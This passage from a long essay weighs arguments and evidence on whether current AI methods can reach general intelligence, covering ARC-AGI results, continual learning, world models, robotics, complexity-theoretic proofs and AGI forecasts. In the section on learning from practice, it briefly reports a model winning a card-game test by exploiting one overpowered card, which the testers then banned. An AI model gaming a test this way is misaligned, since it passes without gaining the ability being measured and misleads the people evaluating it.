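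This is strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot put together a new procedure. It is weaker evidence that they are efficient learners in Chollet's sense, because the score counts only actions taken inside a game, not earlier training, which may have included similar games. A person who needs fifty actions to understand a game has had far less preparation.

Large-scale pretraining is not essential for a fair number of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winner scored on the private puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an open-weight model made to fit on one graphics card. It did not train on the test games. Its agents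 tried short series of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

ARC Prize started its competition to test whether AGI needs new ideas, and it is already developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can invent them. Each new benchmark in the series moves on to another gap in AI's abilities, so the results can show which gaps have closed but not that any gap is permanent.

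### Learning that lasts

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is the essay that believers in scaling quote most. It reviews seventy years of AI research and finds that general methods able to use more computation, namely search and learning, repeatedly beat methods that relied on human knowledge. Its examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. Many readers consider language models the latest example.

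Richard Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say, while animals learn what happens when they act. In his view, a model that predicts the next word has no goal in the world and isn't corrected by what happens after it answers. He sees training on human text as another way of building in human knowledge, so he thinks the bitter lesson counts against language models in the long run. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

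Reinforcement learning partly addresses his objection, since a model trained with a proof checker does learn from the consequences of its attempts. But this learning happens before release. The weights are then frozen, so every conversation starts from the same ones.

Patel made this his main objection in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone the way people teach language models. A student tries once, and at the first mistake the teacher sends them away and writes detailed instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play like that, however good the instructions were. Patel argued that human workers are valuable largely because they build up context and learn from their own failures over months.

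Developers could let a model keep training on its daily work, but this can damage what it already knows. If g(new) is the gradient of the loss on new material and g(old) the gradient on old material, a small training step on the new material changes the old loss by about

ΔL(old) ≈ −η · g(old) · g(new)

where η is the step size and the last two terms form a dot product. When the gradients point in similar directions, the old skill improves along with the new one. When they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises, and after many such steps the model may lose the skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit the problem in ordinary training by mixing all kinds of material together, but an assistant that learned from one office's work would see no such mixture. Companies would also have to store different weights for each customer, and check that users had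 not taught the model something dangerous.

AI developers have mostly used substitutes for long-term learning. A long context window lets a model reread everything that has happened in a task so far, and files let it keep notes between tasks. Someone who reads or hears 150 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in about 18 million words in a working year, or roughly 24 million tokens. A window of a million tokens would hold about two working weeks of that. The rest has to go into notes, which can record a client's deadline more easily than a sense of when the client is about to lose patience.

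In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), Epoch AI tested whether the substitutes work by having models play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game, 10 or 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. None of them improved, and they scored far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 of 21 objectives.

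In this game, the deck of cards serves as the player's health and remaining time, so losing cards ends the day early. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to hazards and could play about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round and lasts about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted fewer than 8 rounds, and they kept doing so game after game. Players also choose their deck in advance, and although the rules allow 32 broad types, every model used one type in at least half of its practice games. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more specific guide later helped more.

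Later models did better. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned. Because a single card could win the game, the score was a poor measure of gradual learning. Ou reported a more informative result in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*: Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

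A broader set of tests supports the same conclusion. *EdgeBench*, from Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, measures how agents improve during long tasks that give them feedback. Each task would take a human expert about 57 hours on average. Agents' average performance followed an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, so later in a run each further gain takes much longer. But across model generations, learning speed doubled roughly every three months.

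All of this learning took place in notes and context, over ten games or a few days, which is far less than a year in a job. A model could also get better at keeping notes on board games because its developers trained it to. Even so, anyone who had claimed that the July result showed a basic limit of frozen weights would have had to withdraw the claim within months. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Patel that continual learning might turn out not to be a barrier, because broad training and long contexts might be enough. The evidence now supports his view more than it did then, but nobody has shown an agent that keeps getting better at a job for a year.

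### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks the way language models predict text does not carry over well to images and video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them. But a colour picture of just 64 by 64 pixels has about 10²⁹⁵⁹² possible versions, far too many for a model to give each one a probability. Video also contains details that nobody can predict, such as how every leaf will move, and a model trained to predict them will use most of its capacity on things that do not matter.

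The simplest way to predict a video is to output one frame and penalise the squared error, which goes wrong whenever there is more than one possible future. Suppose a ball will roll to position −1 or +1 with equal probability. A prediction c has an average error of

½(c + 1)² + ½(c − 1)² = c² + 1

which is smallest when c is 0, a place where the ball never goes. With pixels, the same averaging produces a blur.

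LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns what the system sees now, x, into a list of numbers that summarises it, and also summarises what it sees later, y. A predictor then has to get from the first summary to the second, given an action a:

loss = ‖Predictor(Encoder(x), a) − Encoder(y)‖²

Because the model predicts a summary instead of the pixels, the encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the path of the ball. It could also give every scene the same summary, which would make the loss zero but the system useless. Designers prevent this with extra rules, such as a penalty when the summaries do not vary enough.

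The best-known demonstration comes from Meta, LeCun's former employer. Assran and colleagues (2025) trained *V-JEPA 2* on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. To move a cup, the system predicted a summary of the result of each of many possible actions, then chose the actions whose summary was closest to that of a picture of the goal. It could then use robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, with success rates of roughly 65% to 80%. Those rates are impressive for so little robot data, but still far too low for household use.

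AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop such world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it would begin with fundamental research and could not have a product ready in a few months. The funding is evidence that investors trust LeCun, but evidence for the design itself still comes mainly from experiments like Meta's.

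There are two good replies to LeCun. One is that many current video generators avoid the blur by drawing one sharp sample from the possible futures instead of averaging them. They may waste computation on leaves, but they show that predicting pixels is possible. The other is that language models can build world models when a task requires them. For example, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for unfamiliar games that recorded how the games worked as compact logical rules.

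The second reply is weaker than it seems. LeCun's claim is about continuous, noisy data, such as weather measurements or camera footage of a crowded kitchen. An ARC-AGI-3 game is a grid of cells in 16 colours that changes only when the player acts, which is about as far from such data as a visual task can get. Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee a good model, as with the transformer that predicted orbits accurately without finding the law of gravity. A fair test would train a JEPA, a video generator and a language model on the same video with the same computing budget, then have each control a robot in a room that none had seen.

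### Rules that always hold

Gary Marcus traces the unreliability of neural networks to something older than language models. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a small network that learns to copy binary numbers, with one input and one output for each digit. It trains only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0. Gradient descent changes the weight from input i to output j in proportion to

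(error of output j) × (value of input i)

The last input is always 0 in the training examples, so the weights leading from it never change, and the network learns to make the last output 0. Given 1011, it outputs 1010. A person who saw the same examples would guess that the output equals the input, a rule that applies to any number. Marcus concluded that AI needs symbols, meaning variables and operations that apply to every value of a variable. He has long proposed neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules.

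A language model can solve the copying example by writing a one-line program that returns its input. The program works for every number because the computer running it applies the rule exactly. Language models that made mistakes in long procedures did much better once they could run code, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis used Lean. A system that combines a language model with such tools is neurosymbolic in the plain sense of the word. Marcus agrees, and argued in 2025 that the use of code by models such as o3 had vindicated his view.

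Experiments on ARC-AGI differed in how much rules added to a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a solver that has no neural network and searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, more than either scored alone but far below the 2026 winner's 91.25%.

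Programs helped more when a language model wrote them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Claude models scored about 99% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%, whereas Sol had scored 13% on the same games with the official harness. The new scores are probably too high, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. ARC Prize had not verified the results. Still, these reruns could hardly account for most of Sol's rise from 13% to 95%.

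Marcus wanted more than a network with a calculator. In a stronger version of his proposal, the rules are part of how the system thinks. He called Astra's shorthand for ARC-AGI-3 "extraordinarily vindicating", but added that the key question was how robust the ability is. Astra wrote its rules as text and applied them with the same network, so nothing guaranteed that it would apply them correctly. Writing the rules as a program does guarantee this, but the network still has to choose which program to write. If it misunderstands a tax law, its program will calculate the wrong tax every time.

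Marcus was right that neural networks benefit from exact rules, but, as his critics argued, researchers did not have to replace the networks. The networks learned to use tools that programmers had relied on for decades.

### Skill with a body

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers were good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was easier to get computers to perform at an adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests than to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to ...". He explained that abstract thought is recent, whereas evolution has spent hundreds of millions of years improving the senses and movement, so skills like walking feel easy because we do the difficult work unconsciously.

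In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that robots will be slow to learn to use their hands because companies train them on videos of people at work, which don't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of the most sensitive kinds. When researchers numbed a person's fingertips, lighting a match took about four times as long, even though the person could still see and move normally. Brooks adds that speech and image recognition succeeded with data that engineers had spent decades learning to capture, and that engineers have no comparable experience with capturing touch.

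Driverless cars show that machines can perform well at some physical tasks without hands. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, based on more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but others can check the records of injury crashes, and small choices of method are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

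The same article reports that on 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A new driver might brake too late in situations that a Waymo handles well, but would understand at once what a row of police cars means. Waymo's average safety record is real, but it measures how well the cars handle usual driving rather than their ability to make sense of rare situations.

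Waymo's cars are also specialists, so they provide little evidence about whether general-purpose models can control a body. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested this in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), with ten tasks for a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Few people would have expected a text predictor to do this a few years earlier. But a simulator can only approximate friction and touch, which Brooks thinks matter most.

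Real robots have done better in narrower settings. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and the same parts arrive on those lines in much the same way all day. Homes are harder, and even with 96% success a robot would mishandle about two of every 50 dishes.

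If general intelligence means the ability to do the mental tasks that people can do, poor manual dexterity does not rule it out, since a person who loses the use of their hands is no less intelligent. But understanding an unusual road closure is a mental task, even though it arises while driving.

### Do the laboratories expect to need new ideas?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, did as much as anyone to start the race to scale. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that AI was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career for a second student who practises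 for 100 hours and does nearly as well.

Many people took this to mean that scaling had stopped working. Sutskever corrected them a few days later, writing that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. His prediction of continued improvement has held up well, given what happened in 2026. His claim that something would be missing is harder to judge because he did not describe it precisely enough for anyone to check whether it is still missing.

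Other leaders differ mainly in how big a new idea they think is needed. Hassabis thinks one or two big ones may be missing. Amodei thinks ordinary progress may fill every gap. OpenAI's November 2026 post on pretraining loss raised the possibility that AI itself could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, in which case new ideas would be necessary but easy to produce. All these people run companies that need investors to believe them. Sutskever and LeCun raise money by saying that something is missing, and Amodei by saying that little is, so their opinions deserve less weight than the tests.

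### Which gaps remain

Ordinary improvement has almost completely closed one gap, the inability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Models could not do this in March 2026, but by December the best of them did it in fewer actions than most people. Developers changed many things at once in those months and have not published how much each change contributed.

Developers have worked around models' difficulty with following exact rules and remembering within a task. Networks still make mistakes in long calculations, but a model that can write a program rarely has to do a long calculation itself. Frozen weights still don't change with experience, but notes and summaries now let a model improve over several games. Code is a complete workaround for arithmetic, but notes preserve only the part of experience that someone can write down.

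Three gaps remain. Models need far more data than people to become competent in the first place, and ARC-AGI scores don't measure this. No agent has been shown to keep learning on the job for months. Machines are still much worse than people at handling unfamiliar objects and making sense of rare situations in the physical world, although they are improving at both.

This counts against the strict reading, because more computation was clearly not the only thing that mattered. Two settings that preserved a model's reasoning tripled its score without any extra training. An entry that fitted on one graphics card beat the score Astra had achieved with the standard harness three months earlier, though on a different set of games. The evidence fits the broad reading much better, since the improvements to training, memory and tools were of the kind researchers make every year.

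The broad reading could still turn out to be false, depending on how researchers close the open gaps. A model that updated its weights every night by gradient descent, after the usual pretraining, would be an extension of current methods. Neither the kind of system Sutton wants nor the one David Silver's company is trying to build would be. JEPA falls in between, because it is a neural network trained by gradient descent to predict, but it predicts its own summary of the world instead of the data.

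## Does any theory show that it can or cannot be done?

A mathematical proof could show that a gap in AI's abilities is permanent, which no experiment can do, and several critics have offered such proofs. People who believe current algorithms can be extrapolated to general intelligence also argue from theory, saying that a machine must understand something to predict it well enough.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts critics' arguments using concepts from theoretical computer science. Some critics think that no computer could produce human-level language, or that doing so would take impossibly long. Others think that a neural network cannot represent the necessary procedure, or that training would never find it from a realistic amount of data. Guerzhoy found that many arguments that sound stronger are actually claims about learning.

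### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

The most ambitious proof comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A program that behaves like a person is certain to exist, and Dr. Ingenia only has to find one that does slightly better than chance:

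P(A(s) is in B(s)) ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of behaviours people might show in that situation. The situation takes n bits to describe, and ε(n) is the required margin over chance, which can be very small.

The proof connects this task to a puzzle. Someone supplies n-bit inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and promises that either a short, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that determining which is true is intractable, meaning the time needed grows faster than any power of n. His result depends on an unproven assumption, closely related to P ≠ NP, that nearly all computer scientists believe.

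If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could give it the examples from the puzzle, test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this several times. The best program would beat chance if and only if a perfect program existed, so this would solve the puzzle quickly. That is impossible, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems people build in the next few decades will be "decoys" that do not match human behaviour even approximately.

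Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because the examples in the puzzle have nothing to do with people. The proof rules out a method that can learn from every source of examples that a computer could efficiently generate. Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that can learn from one source, human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

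Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with photographs and their labels. The same steps would then prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection that neural networks have classified well since 2012. They would even prove that no machine can learn to tell dark photographs from bright ones.

Encrypted messages are an example of data that a machine can't learn to predict. A short program can scramble messages with a secret key, but without the key the results look random, and no realistic number of examples helps. People sometimes encrypt messages, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. But other people can't predict those messages either, so a machine that fails to predict them is not falling short of human ability.

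Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar so low that existing models can test their conclusion. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a loss of about 1.94, which means it typically gave the actual next token in human text a probability of about 14%. A random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. Writing is only part of human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues explicitly apply their result to language.

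Other theorists have reached similar conclusions about worst-case proofs. *Samplability makes learning easier*, a 2025 paper on learning theory, points out that the hardest cases may be hard to find and arguably will not occur in practice. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that one maliciously chosen task is enough to ruin any system's score if the definition of general intelligence requires success on every task, a standard that people would also fail to meet.

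To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a network's built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open.

### Do small errors ruin long answers?

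LeCun's argument against language models fits on one slide. A model writes one token at a time and has to continue from what it has already written. In a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct then shrinks as n grows, just as the chance of finishing a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle does:

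P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of a correct answer is about 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun called auto-regressive LLMs "doomed" and said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he called them doomed again in September 2025.

The algebra is correct, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and an answer never recovers from a mistake. The last assumption matters most. LeCun's own slide cites *Faith and Fate* (2023), which includes a version of the argument without it. Let ε be the chance that a correct answer goes wrong at the next step, and c the chance that a wrong one gets back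 on track. If both stay constant, the probability s of being right changes at each step like this:

s(new) = (1 − ε) · s(old) + c · (1 − s(old))

It stops changing when s equals c/(c + ε). The table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

| Steps | No recovery | 1% chance of recovery per step | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% | 98% |
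| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% | 98% |

Even a modest ability to recover therefore stops the exponential decline. *Faith and Fate* considered only lucky recoveries, but a reasoning model can reread its work and correct it. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that the probability of error can therefore go down as well as up as a model writes out its reasoning.

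An outside checker helps even more. If each of the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the whole proof would have only about a four-in-a-hundred-million chance of being correct. The proof is correct because Lean rejected faulty steps and Claude could try again.

Voting can also reduce the error rate. If three independent attempts at a step are each wrong 1% of the time, a majority is wrong at most 0.03% of the time, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* sampled at least three answers for every move, and a few moves needed more than five rounds of voting. But voting does not help if the model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time.

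Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, challenge the assumption that every token matters equally. They cite research in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context, and they suggest that errors on these key tokens determine whether a long answer succeeds. Even then, longer answers would fail more often. If 9% of tokens were key, with a 1% error rate on those and none elsewhere, a 1,000-token answer would succeed 40% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 0.01% of the time. The success rate stops falling only if the number of key tokens stops growing as answers get longer, which Arbuzov and colleagues suggest but have not measured.

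Some evidence supports LeCun. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context, and that larger models had the same problem. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the problem. LeCun's formula is therefore a fair warning about long answers that neither the model nor anyone else checks. His slide would be right if reasoning and checking counted as a major redesign, but on the broad reading of "current methods" they are an ordinary extension.

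### What can a network compute?

Some limits come from the transformer's design. In a transformer with 80 layers, information passes through 80 stages before the model produces a token, whether the input has ten words or ten thousand. This is a problem for tasks that need more consecutive steps as they get longer. One example is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. A person can follow the ball one swap at a time, but an 80-layer transformer that has to answer immediately has only 80 stages for the whole list.

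William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only a restricted class of problems in one pass. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that class does not include following the ball through a list of swaps of any length. The model can overcome this limit by writing down where the ball is after each swap, because each new position depends only on the previous position and one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that transformers that can write enough intermediate steps can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

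The one-pass limit is therefore a good argument against models that answer immediately, but not against models that reason step by step. The positive result shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

Universal approximation theorems, which people sometimes cite as evidence that neural networks can learn anything, have the same limitation. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved in 1989 that a network with one layer of N hidden units can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function f on a bounded region, if N is large enough:

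|f(x) − Σ cᵢ · σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)| < ε

The sum runs over the network's N units. Here σ is a fixed S-shaped curve, ε is the largest error allowed, and wᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ are the weights. The theorem puts no practical limit on N. A simple way to build such a network is to divide the range of every input into ten parts and assign some units to each combination. Two inputs give 100 combinations, but a black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 inputs and gives 10⁴⁰⁹⁶.

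Even a small network may not learn a function it can represent. Some set of weights would have let Marcus's copying network copy any binary number, but training on even numbers did not produce it. The theorems do rebut the claim that networks cannot represent what intelligence requires. Guerzhoy uses them to reinterpret LeCun's complaint that language models lack world models. On this reading, a large enough network could contain a world model, so the dispute is about whether it would learn one from text.

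### Gödel's theorem and complex systems

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that the human mind is not a computer. For any consistent system of formal rules, F, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a sentence G that in effect means "F cannot prove this sentence". F cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas and Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that G is true, and so can do something that F cannot. They applied the same argument to any computer, because a computer follows some set of formal rules.

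The argument fails at the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. G is true only if F is consistent, and F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". To go further than F, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could know this about a set of rules as complicated as a human brain. Language models also make mistakes and revise their answers, as people do, so they don't behave like a fixed, consistent system of proofs. AI's mathematical results do not refute Lucas and Penrose, because their argument is about sentences that a given system cannot prove.

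Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, which changes constantly, depends on its surroundings and never settles into a fixed pattern. They conclude that no computer can have general intelligence, because computers can run only mathematical models and no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough.

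Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weak where it assumes that a machine must model the brain to match what the brain does. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player without a model of any player's brain. They could reply that chess, unlike conversation, has fixed rules, but they also argued that machines would not master human language. Language models can now converse fluently about almost any subject, which suggests that the kind of complexity Landgrebe and Smith describe is less of an obstacle than they thought.

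### Does compression require understanding?

The believers' argument starts with Claude Shannon, who showed in 1948 that an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to record an event of probability p. An event with a probability of one half takes one bit, and an event with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten. For a text x₁, x₂, …, a model therefore needs a total of

L = Σ −log₂ p(xₜ given the earlier tokens)

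Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that a method called arithmetic coding compresses a long text to within a couple of bits of this total. The sender and the receiver run the same model, so the sender transmits only what the model could not predict. Pretraining loss is the average of the same quantity, in a different unit. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

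Pachocki based his November 2026 argument for tracking loss on this equivalence. He thinks modern AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. Compression seems to require understanding because a rule is usually shorter than a list of examples. A file with a million multiplication problems and their answers becomes much smaller if the compressor can multiply.

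One objection is that a large model could store the text in its weights. A compression contest can rule this out by counting the size of the model. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a transformer that compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million, including the decoder and its initial weights. At two bytes each, the full model's 163 million weights would take about three times that space. But the model learns them as it compresses the file, and the decoder repeats the same learning, so they do not have to be sent. This was the second-best result in the contest's history when it was submitted, yet the program is far from general intelligence.

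Ray Solomonoff described the ideal predictor in the 1960s. It considers every possible computer program whose output begins with the data x seen so far, and gives each a weight that halves for every extra bit of length:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of program)

The predictor calculates the probability that the next bit will be 1 by dividing M(x followed by 1) by M(x). Every explanation that fits the data gets some weight, but simpler ones count for more, because a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 as much weight. If the data come from a program of K bits, the predictor's expected total squared error over an endless sequence is at most about 0.35 × K. It therefore learns any pattern that a computer can produce.

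Marcus Hutter extended this to an ideal agent, AIXI, which uses these predictions to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition that He also quotes. In this theory, perfect prediction and enough computation to plan produce superhuman intelligence.

However, no computer can run Solomonoff's method, because some programs run forever without producing any more output and there is no general way to tell which ones. Even trying every program of exactly 100 bits would mean running about 10³⁰ programs. Solomonoff's guarantee applies to the ideal predictor, whereas a real neural network has a limited size and is trained on limited data by gradient descent. Nobody has derived from the guarantee how much a network of a given size will understand. A finite network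 can predict well and still fail to learn the rule, as the orbit-predicting transformer did.

A model can also reduce its loss a great deal before it has to reason. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires a difficult inference, and learning to make it raises the probability a model gives the right token from 1% to 90%. The model's average loss falls by only 0.00045, about as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a week during its slow years. Arbuzov and colleagues cite evidence that loss on the key 9% of tokens was closely related to performance on other tasks, while loss on the rest was hardly related.

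Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which can be beyond any known method on an ordinary computer. The training objective therefore still rewards improvement beyond human ability, although people sometimes object that a model trained on human text cannot become better than the people who wrote it. But no realistic amount of training on such lists is likely to teach a model to factor numbers of that size, so an achievable predictor can fall far short of the ideal one.

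### What theory leaves to evidence

These results do not settle whether training can find a generally intelligent network with the data and computing power that people can afford. Theory does help identify what researchers should measure. They could test whether the number of examples a model needs grows manageably as situations become more complicated, or so fast that van Rooij and colleagues are right about human behaviour. They could measure how often models notice and correct their own mistakes on long tasks that no program can check. They could also report loss separately for tokens that require reasoning, because average loss can improve even when loss on those tokens does not.

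Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will probably demonstrate it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

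## When do critics and others expect general intelligence, and who has been right?

Until someone proves or demonstrates that current methods can produce general intelligence, people have to rely on forecasts. The published dates range from 2027 to 2200, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different things.

### The critics' dates

Brooks has given one of the latest dates. For *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI and asked each for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. Only two, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Brooks, let Ford attribute their answers to them. Kurzweil gave the earliest year, 2029, and Brooks gave the latest, 2200. Brooks told Ford that AI had nothing "anywhere near as good as an insect", so he was not afraid of superintelligence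 arriving soon.

In January of the same year Brooks had published a list of dated predictions, which he promised to check every year until 2050. None of them mentions AGI, but a few describe steps towards it. According to his mid-2026 *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he expected an AI system with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He did not expect any robot before 2050 to understand people as well as a six-year-old does.

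In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that "we won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)", which does not rule out AGI in 2028 or later. He made a more testable prediction in December 2024, when he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and another is to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. At the end of 2025, Marcus judged that no system had managed more than four of the ten.

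Some other critics of language models expect general intelligence much sooner than Brooks did. LeCun said in October 2024 that the kind of system he wants to build would take years to get working, "if not a decade". Chollet said in 2025 that he had shortened his estimate from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems. Mitchell has avoided naming a year, but in her 2019 book on AI she agreed with a colleague that human-level AI was "really, really far away".

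One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum was far more confident than any of them, and in October 2025 put the chance of AGI by about 2032 at well under 0.1%. The writer's definition required a system to learn from as little data as people do and to match their reliability, creativity and ability to adapt to new problems. A machine that could do most office jobs but needed a thousand times more practice than a person would not qualify. The writer also noted that language models had produced no new scientific discovery or theoretical insight, which stopped being true within a year.

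The dates critics give for general intelligence are a poor guide to what they think of current methods, because each date depends on both whether those methods will be enough and how soon somebody will find better ones if they are not. LeCun, for example, thinks language models are the wrong path but that his own path may take only a decade.

### Two forecasts for 2027

In *The State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review, Benaich (2026), an investor in AI companies, promised to come back and grade its predictions. The last of the nine predictions is just "AGI 2027," and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) adds no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade this a year later. He notes that under the report's rule, a prediction with several conditions is graded on all of them, not on the easiest, but this one has no conditions to check.

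Two other predictions on the same list would reveal more about current methods. One is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. That would require lasting improvement on the job, which no agent has yet shown. The other is that a team of AIs will set its own research agenda and beat human-led research on models, given equal time and computing power.

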